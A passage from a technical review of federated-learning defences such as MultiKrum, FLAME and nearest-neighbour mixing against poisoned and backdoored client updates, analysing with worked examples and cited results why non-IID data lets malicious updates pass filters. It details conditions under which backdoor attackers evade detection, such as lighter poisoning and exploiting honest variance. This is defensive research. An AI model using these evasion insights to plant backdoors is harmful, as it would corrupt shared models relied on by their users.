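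#### Why the two studies may agree

For different degrees of non-IID data, Dou and colleagues report these detection accuracies for FLAME on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious. The last column is a separate test in which each client holds images from only three classes:

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Three classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
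| Scaling | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DBA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of metric, because detection accuracy can stay stable or rise even when a filter accepts many more malicious updates. The rates that Zhuang and colleagues measured for FLAME on VGG19 convert to a detection accuracy of 72.2% with IID clients and 74.5% with non-IID clients, although MAR rose from 0% to 16.6%. Only one update in ten was malicious, so accepting more malicious updates lowered detection accuracy by 1.7 points, while accepting more honest updates raised it by 4 points. The same thing happens on ResNet18, where detection accuracy rises from 75.6% to 76.8%.

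It is also unclear which end of the scale represents the most skewed data. In their experimental set-up, Dou and colleagues define the degree as the q of the label-group split, so 0.1 is IID and 0.9 is highly skewed. But they later use a degree of 0.1 in a test of "extreme data heterogeneity". If the second description is right, the table runs from most to least skewed, and all three of FLAME's scores are 6 to 8 points lower at the most skewed end than at the least skewed, which would agree with the 2024 study.

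According to the paper, another defence, FLDetector, struggles when client data are highly heterogeneous. Under the trim attack, its accuracy was 0.89 at a degree of 0.1 and 1.00 at 0.9. This fits the reversed scale but doesn't settle which scale the paper used, because the formula in the set-up is explicit.

The test with three classes per client clearly shows that severe skew hurt FLAME's detection. All three scores are lower than at the default degree of 0.5, as are those for the other three attacks the paper tested. The largest drop was from 0.77 to 0.67, under the adaptive attack. Under the simpler attacks in the table, scores fell by only 1 to 4 points.

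Training also differed between the studies. Dou and colleagues describe each client taking a single gradient step per round. In the 2024 study, each client made two passes over its data, or about 16 steps on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64 images. More local steps allow the models of clients with different data to diverge more, so the same q could produce more varied updates in the 2024 study. Neither study varied the number of local steps to test this.

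### Results from a later benchmark

The 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues tested both rules again and produced a very different picture of FLAME. It used CIFAR-10, ResNet18, and ten of 100 clients per round, much like Zhuang and colleagues. The server sampled clients at random, so the number of malicious updates varied between rounds. The MAR figures below are 100% minus the benchmark's recall. BSR is the average over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack, and all results are in percent:

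| Attack | FedAvg BSR | FLAME MAR | FLAME BSR | MultiKrum MAR | MultiKrum BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2 | 88.5 | 84.2 | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| DBA | 37.8 | 64.4 | 49.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Edge-case | 46.6 | 93.0 | 58.0 | 16.5 | 35.4 |
| A3FL | 96.9 | 89.7 | 99.6 | 15.5 | 60.5 |
| IBA | 100.0 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 18.2 | 100.0 |

FLAME accepted most of the malicious updates from every attack, and its BSR was never lower than FedAvg's. The precision figures in the benchmark imply that it rejected about four updates per round, so it accepted close to its minimum of six. Random selection at that rate would accept about 60% of malicious updates, and FLAME's MAR was higher than that in all five tests. Under the fixed trigger, each accepted malicious update had a weight of about one sixth instead of one tenth, which helps explain why the BSR rose from 58% to 84%.

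MultiKrum did much better, but Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would have. It rejected exactly that many updates. Its MAR was about 17%, compared with more than 80% if it had rejected the same number at random, and its BAR works out at about 97%. These figures are a best case, because a server without that number must either reject more honest updates or risk accepting more malicious ones.

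This advantage also affects the test without attackers. FLAME's false positive rate was 39.3%, almost the 40% that its minimum group size allows with ten clients. MultiKrum's was 0.0%, but the server had told it that there was nothing to reject, so that figure is no evidence of good judgement. With f = 0 it accepted every update, just as FedAvg does. Even so, the benchmark gives accuracies of 74.8% for FedAvg and 72.5% for MultiKrum. A gap of more than two points can therefore arise without any filtering, and FLAME's 72.6% is not clear evidence that its filter reduced accuracy. (The tables with these figures don't name the dataset.)

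MultiKrum's MAR was between 15% and 18% in every row of the table above, while its BSR ranged from 3.4% to 100%. A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger itself, and these triggers can work partly without malicious updates. According to Dao and colleagues, up to 60% of triggered CIFAR-10 images already received the attacker's label before the malicious clients began to poison the model, and no rule for selecting updates can prevent that part of the attack.

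Two remarks in the paper do not match this table. According to the paper, MultiKrum brought the BSR below 20% for the first three attacks, but the table lists 35.4% for the edge-case attack. The paper also describes precision and recall as falling to near-random or ineffective levels for all methods under A3FL and IBA, but MultiKrum's stayed above 80%.

#### Two very different rates for FLAME

For a square trigger on ResNet18, FLAME's MAR with non-IID clients was 5.6% in the 2024 study and 88.5% in the benchmark. The set-ups differed in several ways that could matter:

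- Dao and colleagues started the attack on a model that had already trained for more than 2,000 rounds. The 2024 runs lasted 200 rounds in total.
- Malicious clients in the benchmark poisoned 20 of every 64 training images, or 31%. In the 2024 study they poisoned half.
- The benchmark divided the data by a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, so a client need not have had any close peers, as it did in the label groups of the 2024 study.
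- A round in the benchmark could contain several malicious updates, which might resemble one another.

None of the published comparisons here varies these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Lighter poisoning late in training would plausibly make malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. But if FLAME could not tell them apart at all, its MAR would be about 60%, so a rate of 88.5% means that malicious updates were more likely than honest ones to fall in the main group. The two implementations of FLAME may also differ, for instance in whether they compare whole models or updates. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate for a new system.

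MultiKrum's rates are easier to reconcile. Its MAR was 3.0% in the 2024 study, where it accepted four updates, and 17.0% in the benchmark, where it accepted eight or nine in a typical round with attackers. Both rates were well below the chance level.

#### Handwriting divided by writer

MultiKrum's advantage did not carry over fully to FEMNIST, where Dao and colleagues treated each of 3,550 writers as a client and sampled 30 per round. Over 100 rounds, the recall figures give these rates:

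| Attack | FLAME MAR | MultiKrum MAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 30.6% | 73.7% |
| DBA | 20.6% | 63.2% |
| Edge-case | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| A3FL | 37.0% | 86.1% |
| IBA | 98.7% | 99.8% |

FLAME now has the lower MAR in every row, but it also rejects far more clients. With 30 updates, its minimum group is 16, so it can reject up to 14 per round. MultiKrum rejected only as many as were malicious, about three on average. Under the fixed trigger, precision (the malicious share of the rejected updates) was 26.3% for MultiKrum and 13.5% for FLAME, while rejecting clients at random would give a little over 10%. FLAME caught more malicious updates mainly because it rejected many more updates overall.

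MultiKrum missed almost three quarters of the malicious updates under the fixed trigger, even when given their exact number, compared with 17% on CIFAR-10. The real differences between writers may explain the gap, but the two tests also used different networks, images, and numbers of clients per round.

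## Why non-IID data weakens distance-based selection

MultiKrum and FLAME accept an update when enough other updates lie near it. This works as long as benign updates lie close together and malicious ones lie further out. When clients hold different kinds of data, the benign updates move apart, while the malicious ones can stay where they were. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* lists closely grouped benign updates as one of the conditions robust aggregation depends on.

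### The distance between two honest updates

Write an honest client's update as uᵢ = μᵢ + noise. The mean μᵢ is what client i would send on average if it repeated its training many times from the same shared model, with its examples in a different random order each time. The noise is what one particular run adds, and σ² is its expected squared length. For two honest clients with independent noise,

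E‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = 2σ² + ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖².

The first term is sampling noise. The second comes from the difference between the two clients' data, and is close to zero when the data are IID. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) also separates the two effects, using ζ² for the average squared distance between an honest client's mean and the mean over all honest clients. For two honest clients picked at random, the expected squared distance is then 2σ² + 2ζ².

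An operator can reduce the noise term by having clients use larger batches, but this leaves the data term unchanged. Longer local training worsens the problem because the data term grows faster than the noise term. If clients take T steps and their gradients change little along the way, the distance between two clients' means grows T-fold and its square grows T²-fold, while the noise variance grows only T-fold.

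For malicious updates, a lemma that Bareilles and colleagues prove is useful. The average squared distance between the members of two groups equals the squared distance between the groups' means plus the variances of both groups. Let h be the mean of the honest updates and V their variance, meaning their average squared distance from h. The average squared distance from any single update x to the honest ones is then

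‖x − h‖² + V.

This mean squared distance averages 2V over the honest updates. A malicious update x is therefore closer to the honest updates than a typical honest update is whenever ‖x − h‖² < V. MultiKrum counts only the nearest neighbours, so this isn't its exact condition for acceptance, but it shows why more varied data help the attacker. They increase V, so a malicious update can be farther from the honest mean h, up to a distance of √V, and still meet the condition.

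### The six-client round with more varied clients

In the original six-client round, V was 0.03 and the malicious update's squared distance from the honest mean was 3.9, about 130 times as large. MultiKrum rejected it easily. Now multiply the honest clients' deviations from 1.0 by ten. They send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the malicious client still sends 3.0. As before, f = 1, m = 4 and each score uses three neighbours:

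| Update | Three smallest squared distances | Krum score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 4, 9 | 14 | reject |
| 0 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | accept |
| 1 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | accept |
| 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | accept |
| 4 | 1, 4, 9 | 14 | reject |
| 3 (malicious) | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | accept |

MultiKrum accepts the malicious update and rejects two honest ones, so the MAR is 100% and the BAR is 60%. The accepted updates average 1.5, while the honest updates average 1.2. FedAvg would also have returned 1.5, so rejecting the two honest updates did not improve the result.

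The attacker did nothing differently, but the best honest score rose from 0.06 to 6 because the honest clients moved apart, and the malicious score fell from 10.5 to 6 because some of them moved towards the malicious update. The malicious update also lowered its neighbours' scores. If MultiKrum had counted only honest neighbours, the updates at 2 and 4 would have scored 9 and 29.

With these numbers, MultiKrum's decision changes when the honest deviations are about 6.7 times their original size. The honest update that began at 1.3 is then at 3.0, the same value as the malicious one. Using four neighbours per score instead of three doesn't help, because MultiKrum still accepts the same four updates.

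The condition ‖x − h‖² < V applies in any number of dimensions and depends only on distances, so an update can point in an unusual direction and still be nearer to the honest mean than most honest updates are. A model with one parameter does make the problem look more inevitable than it is. As honest clients spread out along a line, they eventually surround any fixed point on it, but in a real model a backdoor may shift the parameters in a direction along which honest updates barely differ.

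### The same effect on FLAME's angles

If FLAME compares whole models, its cosine distances are nearly proportional to squared distances between updates, so the argument above applies directly. If it compares updates, the angles between them matter instead of the distances. Suppose each honest update is the sum of a part shared by all honest clients and a client-specific part, which is orthogonal to the shared part and to every other client's specific part. If the specific part is r times as long as the shared part, the cosine of the angle between two honest updates is 1/(1 + r²). The angle grows from 0° at r = 0 to 60° at r = 1 and 84° at r = 3.

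A malicious update also has a shared part, because the attacker wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs. If its specific part is shorter than those of the honest updates, the malicious update makes a smaller angle with the honest updates than they make with one another.

The ten-client FLAME round shows the effect if the eight honest directions are multiplied by ten, so that they run from 0 to 140 degrees, while the two malicious clients stay at 30 and 31. The malicious pair is then among the honest clients. As the threshold tightens, the honest clients at 140, 100 and 70 degrees drop out first. FLAME accepts both malicious clients and rejects at least three honest ones.

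Nguyen and colleagues aimed for a defence that makes no assumption about whether client data are IID. But FLAME's filter depends on backdoored models lying at a larger angle than honest ones, and how large an honest model's angle can be depends on the data.

The problem can also grow during training. When the model minimises the average loss, the honest clients' gradients average to zero, but each client's own gradient is zero only if that model is also best for the client's data. Otherwise, as training approaches this minimum, the shared part of the gradients shrinks towards zero while the client-specific parts remain, so r keeps increasing.

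### Honest clients with rare data

The honest clients that lose out are usually those whose data few others share. Take n = 10 and f = 2, so that each Krum score uses six neighbours, and suppose that all ten clients are honest but hold two different kinds of data. Let D² be the squared distance between the two groups' means, and assume it is much larger than the noise. Each neighbour that a client has to take from the other group adds about D² to its score:

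| Group sizes | Added to scores in the larger group | Added to scores in the smaller group | Accepted at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0 | 5D² | four from the larger group |
| 6 and 4 | D² | 3D² | four from the larger group |
| 5 and 5 | 2D² | 2D² | noise decides |

A client avoids the penalty only if six others hold similar data. With groups of six and four, MultiKrum ignores 40% of the clients in every such round. With m = 8, it would accept two of the four, but it would still reject both clients with rare data in the first row. According to *SpectralKrum*, when the groups are the same size, Krum may switch between them from round to round.

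Karimireddy and colleagues measured the cost of this with no malicious clients at all. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 clients, using a dataset in which each successive class had only a fraction of the examples of the one before. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Rule | IID clients | Non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 |
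| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Plain averaging lost no accuracy, so the non-IID data were not inherently hard to learn from. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with the three robust rules learned only the two or three largest classes.

A model that recognizes only three of the ten digits can still reach 80% or 90% accuracy if those digits make up most of the test data. If each class were half the size of the one before, the two largest would make up about 75% of the examples and the three largest about 87.5%. On a test set with equally common digits, a model that recognizes only two or three of them would score 20% to 30%. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy on imbalanced data could easily miss that the model fails to recognize a class.

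The experiment did not include MultiKrum, which accepts more updates than Krum and would probably lose less. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must choose honest clients and choose each of them about equally often.

In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result for Krum with a much larger experiment. They trained image classifiers in 496 configurations, ten times each, and compared FedAvg, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Krum had trouble on the more strongly non-IID datasets and did worse than the other rules when every client was benign.

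A federated system can need its clients' rare data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, give the example of kangaroo pictures, which come only from Australia or from zoos. If a filter rejects the few clients with such pictures, the shared model has no data for learning to recognize kangaroos. Wang and colleagues consider such losses inevitable for methods that look for outliers, because an outlier may result from unusual data, an attack, or both.

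### Why the server cannot tell the two apart

A better way of comparing updates would not remove this difficulty. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 5. If all ten are honest and the two hold rare data, the correct average is 1. If the two are malicious, the correct average is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Returning 0 is wrong by 1 in the first case, and returning 1 is wrong by 1 in the second. Returning 0.5 minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still wrong by 0.5 in both.

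The general case takes only a little more algebra. Let a share δ of the clients send updates at distance D from everyone else's. The two possible correct answers are δD apart, so the server's error is at least δD/2 in one of the two situations. When everyone is honest, the variance between clients is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D². The squared error is therefore at least

δ²D²/4 = δζ²/(4(1 − δ)).

In the example, δ = 0.2, D = 5 and ζ² = 4, so the minimum is 0.25, the square of 0.5. The minimum is zero only when there are no potential attackers (δ = 0) or when honest clients do not differ (ζ = 0).

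This calculation covers a single round, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove a result of the same form for a whole training run. For any training algorithm, there are clients for which the squared length of the average honest gradient at the end of training is at least of order δζ². More rounds or computation cannot lower this bound, because a malicious client can behave in every round exactly as an honest client with unusual data would.

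In another experiment, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and sent updates indistinguishable from honest ones. Krum's accuracy on handwritten digits was 90.4% with IID clients but 37.3% with non-IID clients. Plain averaging reached 93.2% with IID clients and 92.7% with non-IID clients, so on non-IID data Krum reduced accuracy far more than the attack alone could.

The server can do better only with information from outside the updates. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) argues on this basis for attestation, in which a client's hardware certifies which software the client ran. Like the discussion above, it says that Krum and similar rules fall short because anomaly detection cannot separate adversarial updates from natural variation between clients. However, a certificate that a client ran the correct training code does not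 show that its training data were correctly labelled.

### What the proofs promise

MultiKrum's proof of robustness covers non-IID clients, but the guarantee is weaker than the word "robustness" suggests, so it does not contradict the argument above.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define two properties, one for a training algorithm and one for an aggregation rule. A training algorithm is (f, ε)-Byzantine resilient if, despite f malicious clients, it produces a model at which the squared length of the average honest gradient is at most ε. (At a length of zero, no small step would improve the honest clients' average loss.) An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

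‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · V_S

for every set S of n − f updates, where x̄_S is the mean of the updates in S and V_S their variance. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server does not know which n − f clients are honest. The robustness coefficient κ* of Bareilles and colleagues is the smallest κ for which the condition holds.

The guarantee limits the error relative to the honest variance, and says nothing about which updates the rule accepts. The two versions of the six-client round make this clear:

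| | Original round | More varied clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest variance | 0.03 | 2.96 |
| Malicious update | rejected | accepted |
| Error of MultiKrum's result | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Squared error ÷ honest variance | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Largest error the guarantee allows | 0.38 | 3.8 |

By this measure MultiKrum did better in the second round, where it accepted the malicious update and rejected two honest ones. The guarantee is also much looser in that round. For n = 6, f = 1 and m = 4, the upper bound of Bareilles and colleagues is κ* ≤ 4.8, which allows an error of up to √4.8 ≈ 2.2 times the honest standard deviation, or 3.8. With an honest mean of 1.2, the aggregate could then be anywhere from −2.6 to 5.0, a wider range than the updates cover.

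For general n, f and m, the upper bound is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × the smaller of (√2 + 1)² and (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)².

In their Theorem 1, Bareilles and colleagues print this result with the inequality backwards, which makes it a lower bound. Their proof ends with "at most", and they call the result an upper bound in the surrounding text, so anyone who copies the formula should reverse the inequality sign.

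They also prove lower bounds. For ten updates and f = 2, the true coefficient lies somewhere in these ranges:

| Rule | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum (m = 1) | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, m = 4 | 0.33 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, m = 8 | 1.33 | 4.4 |

The coefficient is at least 0.33 for any rule with these values of n and f, so no choice of m can stop the permitted squared error from growing in proportion to the variance of the honest updates.

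The proof of the lower bound for m = 8 uses what amounts to a small non-IID round. Six honest clients send 0, two honest clients with unusual data send −1, and two malicious clients send 0.99. The malicious pair is slightly closer to 0 than the honest pair at −1, so MultiKrum accepts it along with the six zeros and rejects the honest pair. Its result is about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. FedAvg would have returned almost exactly 0, which is about half as far from the honest mean. If the pair at −1 had been malicious and the pair at 0.99 honest, MultiKrum's result would have equalled the honest mean.

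With 100 clients and f = 1, Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98, while the minimum for any rule is 0.01. Krum's error can therefore be about as large as the typical difference between clients, even when very few clients are malicious.

#### From one round to a trained model

Allouah and colleagues also show what κ means for training. Let G² be a bound on the variance between the honest clients' gradients, the same quantity as ζ² above. After T rounds with a suitable step size, the squared length of the average honest gradient is at most

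4κG² + C/T,

where C depends on the starting model and the shape of the loss. The second term vanishes with longer training, but the first does not. With IID clients G is zero, so training eventually reaches a point where the average honest gradient is zero, whatever the malicious clients send.

With non-IID clients and κ = 4.4, the first term is about 17.7G². Its square root is 4.2G, so the theorem guarantees progress only while the average honest gradient is more than about four times as long as the typical difference between clients. If the differences are larger, the guarantee still holds but is weak. The theorem also assumes that each client sends one exact gradient per round, but federated clients usually take several noisy steps.

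Allouah and colleagues propose mixing updates before selection to reduce the variance among honest updates. Clients may also agree more than the worst case assumes. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the limit of order δζ² no longer applies if the differences between clients shrink along with the average gradient, which happens when a model has enough parameters to fit every client's data at once. Honest updates then become more alike as training goes on, so an attacker's update stands out more.

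They consider this realistic for modern networks, but their theorem requires a strong version of it. The clients' average squared difference from the mean gradient must be less than 1/(60cδ) times that gradient's squared length, where c is a constant of the aggregation rule and δ is the fraction of malicious clients. If c were 1 and 20% of clients were malicious, this would be 1/12, so a typical client's gradient could differ from the mean by at most 29% of the mean's length. The factor of 60 is probably due in part to the method of proof, and training may well succeed with larger differences. A client that holds only two of ten classes seems unlikely to meet the condition early in training.

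### Tests of FLAME under six kinds of skew

Experiments on strongly non-IID data show how weak these guarantees can be. *ProDiGy* (2025) compared several robust rules on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious. On non-IID data, the existing rules were often no more accurate under their worst attack than random guessing (about 10%).

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test for backdoors. It examined nine defences that filter updates before aggregation, including FLAME but not MultiKrum. By default, 30 of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server sampled 25 clients per round. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its data, and the main attack was DBA. Five of the six datasets contained images, and the other contained loan applications.

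Ye and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it brought the BSR below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than 3%. Defences generally succeeded when they caught more than 95% of malicious clients (a MAR below 5%). With an average of 7.5 malicious updates per round, one gets through about every three rounds at a MAR of 5%. Zhuang and colleagues found a low average BSR at a MAR of 17%, but they had only one malicious update per round, so one got through about every six rounds. A MAR that is safe in one system may therefore be too high in another with more attackers.

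To see why FLAME worked in some settings but not others, Ye and colleagues plotted the clients in two dimensions according to their distances from one another. On CIFAR-10, they found the following:

| How clients differ | Honest and malicious clients in the plot | FLAME's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (IID) | clearly apart | works |
| Random noise added to images | clearly apart | works |
| Two classes per client | clearly apart | works |
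| Three classes per client | honest clients scattered | works |
| Dirichlet labels, α = 0.5 | honest clients scattered | works |
| Unequal amounts of data | malicious close to honest | works |
| Dirichlet labels, α = 0.1 | malicious close to honest | fails |

At α = 0.1, the BSR with FLAME was 91.9%. In the three rows above it, the filter worked even though the boundary between honest and malicious updates had blurred. Ye and colleagues attribute that success to FLAME's clustering, which treats every client outside the largest group as malicious. This catches malicious clients but also rejects honest ones. With 25 clients, the largest group needs only 13 members, while an average round has 17.5 honest clients, so BAR could be as low as 74% even if the filter accepted no malicious updates.

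In the plots, clients with two classes each looked easier to separate than clients with three, even though their data is more skewed. If each plot shows only one round, this may be due to chance.

#### The boundary for FLAME

Ye and colleagues then increased the skew in small steps. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once the skew went beyond α = 0.4, and also when each client held one class. They argue that every defence of this kind must have such a boundary, which agrees with the argument about rare data and attacks.

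The threshold of α = 0.4 does not necessarily hold in other systems. Dao and colleagues found that FLAME accepted 64% of malicious updates under the same type of attack at α = 0.5, which should be safe if that threshold held. They sampled 10 clients per round instead of 25 and began the attack after the model had already trained for a long time.

For each class, Ye and colleagues drew the shares that went to the different clients, so clients had different amounts of data as well as different labels. With ten equally common classes, the standard deviation of the clients' dataset sizes is about 45% of the mean at α = 0.5 and about 100% at α = 0.1. Part of FLAME's failure at α = 0.1 may therefore come from unequal amounts of data. They found across four image datasets that unequal amounts weaken FLAME, because a malicious client with little data sends an update that carries less of the backdoor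 and looks more like an honest one.

#### Which differences matter most

Differences in labels did the most harm. Noise added to the images made almost no difference, and most defences also succeeded on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset. The FEMNIST result is less reassuring because Ye and colleagues divided the writers evenly among the clients. If they used all of the roughly 3,550 writers, each of 100 clients held the work of about 35, and mixing that many people's handwriting removes most of the difference between clients. When Dao and colleagues made each writer a separate client, MultiKrum missed most of the malicious updates even when given their exact number.

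The loan data was split more naturally, with one client for each of 51 states and territories, so clients differed in both the amount and kind of data they held. Only two of the nine defences worked on this data, and FLAME was not one of them.

Harder learning tasks also made detection harder. The defences failed in almost all cases on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images, with more variety among them. They also failed more often when Ye and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-34 or ResNet-50. This fits the earlier finding that non-IID data raised the MAR much more on one network than on another. Ye and colleagues suggest that on a complex task, even honest clients with similar data train in inconsistent directions.

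#### How much the attacker poisons

The study also varied the poisoned share of a malicious client's data between 10% and 50%. FLAME generally did better as the share rose, because heavier poisoning made malicious updates easier to distinguish. More passes by malicious clients over their data had a similar effect. With two classes per client, FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass and succeeded when they made three, six or nine.

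This fits the earlier suggestion that lighter poisoning contributed to FLAME's high MAR in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. It also limits what an operator can infer from a test against a heavily poisoned client, since a real attacker could poison more lightly.

#### One class per client

In a separate test, each honest client held images of only one class, and the attacker gave a chosen label to unusual images from the edge of the data distribution. Ye and colleagues point out that every client, honest or malicious, then assigns a single label to its own distinctive set of images, and no other client has the data to check whether that label is right.

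FLAME and seven of the other eight defences failed. The exception was FoolsGold, which detects clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. It worked because the malicious clients had the same data, while the honest clients' data all differed. Under two of the failed defences, the malicious clients even looked more trustworthy than the honest ones, because the shared model had learned more from the attackers' consistent updates than from the honest clients' conflicting ones. Ye and colleagues do not consider FoolsGold's success reliable, since an attacker can avoid sending such similar updates.

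A small clean dataset on the server did not solve the problem either. FLTrust, a defence by Cao and colleagues, compares each update with one the server trains on its own trusted data. In the non-IID tests, it typically caught only 45% to 55% of malicious clients and left the BSR above 92%. An honest client's update also lies far from the trusted one when the client's data differ from the server's. Outside information therefore helps only if it covers the kinds of data that unusual honest clients hold.

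Ye and colleagues are generally pessimistic about filtering updates as a defence against backdoors, but they still recommend FLAME and two of the other methods when client data differ only mildly. Following that advice requires an estimate of how much the data differ, and a server that never sees the data cannot observe α directly.

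## How to adapt the procedure to non-IID clients

Several methods try to keep the honest updates that MultiKrum and FLAME reject when clients hold different data. Some average similar updates before selection. Others give the server trusted data, or compare each client only with peers that hold similar data. Most of the evidence comes from each method's designers, who also chose the attacks and ran the competing rules, so it probably favours their method.

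### Mixing updates before selection

Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), a step that runs before MultiKrum or another robust rule:

1. For each update, find the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
2. Replace the update with the average of those n − f.
3. Run the robust rule on the n mixed vectors.

In the six-client round with more varied data, f = 1, so each average leaves out only the most distant update:

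| Client sends | Left out | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 (malicious) | −1 | 2 |

Mixing reduces the variance of the honest clients' vectors from 2.96 to 0.24, but moves their mean from 1.2 to 1.4. All six mixed vectors then have the same Krum score, so MultiKrum breaks the tie by client number. With m = 4, it returns a value between 1.25 and 1.75, compared with 1.5 without mixing, so mixing doesn't reliably help in this round.

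Mixing works much better in the original round, where the honest clients sent 0.8 to 1.3 and the malicious client sent 3.0. Each honest client's mix excludes the 3.0, so all five mixed vectors equal the honest mean, 1.02. The malicious client's mixed vector is 1.46, and MultiKrum rejects it. The result is 1.02, an improvement on the 0.95 that MultiKrum returned alone. The honest update of 1.3, which MultiKrum rejected before, now counts as much as the other honest updates.

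#### Why MAR and BAR no longer fit

After mixing, an aggregator can reject a client's vector and still include that client's update in the result. In the varied round, all six mixed vectors contain the malicious 3. MultiKrum could reject the malicious client's own vector, for an apparent MAR of 0%, and the malicious update would still have a weight of 1/5 in the result, compared with 1/6 under FedAvg. In the original round, MultiKrum accepts four of the five honest clients' vectors, for an apparent BAR of 80%, although all five honest updates have equal weight in the result.

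An operator can measure the weight of each original update instead. If cⱼ of the m accepted vectors contain client j's update, that update's weight in the final average is

cⱼ/(m(n − f)).

The operator can add up these weights over the malicious updates to get their total influence, then compare it with k/n, their share under FedAvg. No update can have a weight above 1/(n − f). For ten updates and f = 2, the limit is 12.5%, half the weight of an update that MultiKrum accepts at m = 4 without mixing.

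The same formula makes NNM more efficient to run with MultiKrum. Each mixed vector is a known average of the original updates, so the server can calculate all the Krum scores from the inner products between those updates. It then takes one weighted average of the originals, without storing n mixed vectors. The total computation is still on the order of n²d, as for MultiKrum alone.

#### The theoretical gain

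Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, then the same rule after NNM has a coefficient of at most

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

When f is a small fraction of n, κ′ is also small, whereas Krum's coefficient without mixing is still about 1 or more. With 100 updates and f = 5, mixing lowers the upper bound on MultiKrum's coefficient at m = 95 from about 1.9 to 1.2.

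For larger f, the formula can give a worse bound than the rule had before mixing. With ten updates and f = 2, the bound for MultiKrum at m = 8 rises from 4.4 to 10.8. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng et al., 2026) gives the break-even point as f/n = κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always below 1/9. Above that share of malicious clients, the theorem does not guarantee an improvement, though mixing may still help in practice.

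#### Test results

All the main experiments by Allouah and colleagues were above that limit, and NNM usually helped anyway. They trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and strongly skewed labels (α = 0.1). The table gives each rule's accuracy, in percent, under the worst of five untargeted attacks:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
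| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Plain averaging without an attacker reached 98.0%, so even the best result was 19 points lower. Under one of the five attacks, NNM lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. The figures are also somewhat high, because each is the highest test accuracy reached during training, and a server without test data can't tell when to stop.

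They also used α = 1 and 10, but on CIFAR-10 they left out α = 0.1 because the dataset is harder. The tests did not include MultiKrum, FLAME or backdoor attacks. Clients sent updates after every batch, so their models had less time to drift apart than in ordinary federated learning. All five attacks are older than NNM, although the experimenters tuned two of them to be stronger.

#### Bucketing

The middle column of the table shows an earlier method by Karimireddy and colleagues. The server randomly shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. With s = 2, the average of two honest updates has about half the variance of a single update.

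However, one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. Suppose two of ten updates are malicious and s = 2. With probability 8/9, the two fall into different buckets and contaminate two of the five averages, so 40% of the rule's inputs are contaminated instead of 20%. Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 then fails, because n = 5 and 2f + 2 = 6. If a rule can withstand almost half of its inputs being malicious, buckets of two reduce that limit to a quarter of the updates in the worst case, according to Wang, Sheng and colleagues.

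### Comparing updates with trusted data

FLTrust, the defence by Cao and colleagues, needs a small clean dataset on the server. In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on its own data, which gives a reference update r.
2. Each client's update uᵢ gets a trust score, max(0, cos(uᵢ, r)), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
3. The server rescales every update to the length of r.
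4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

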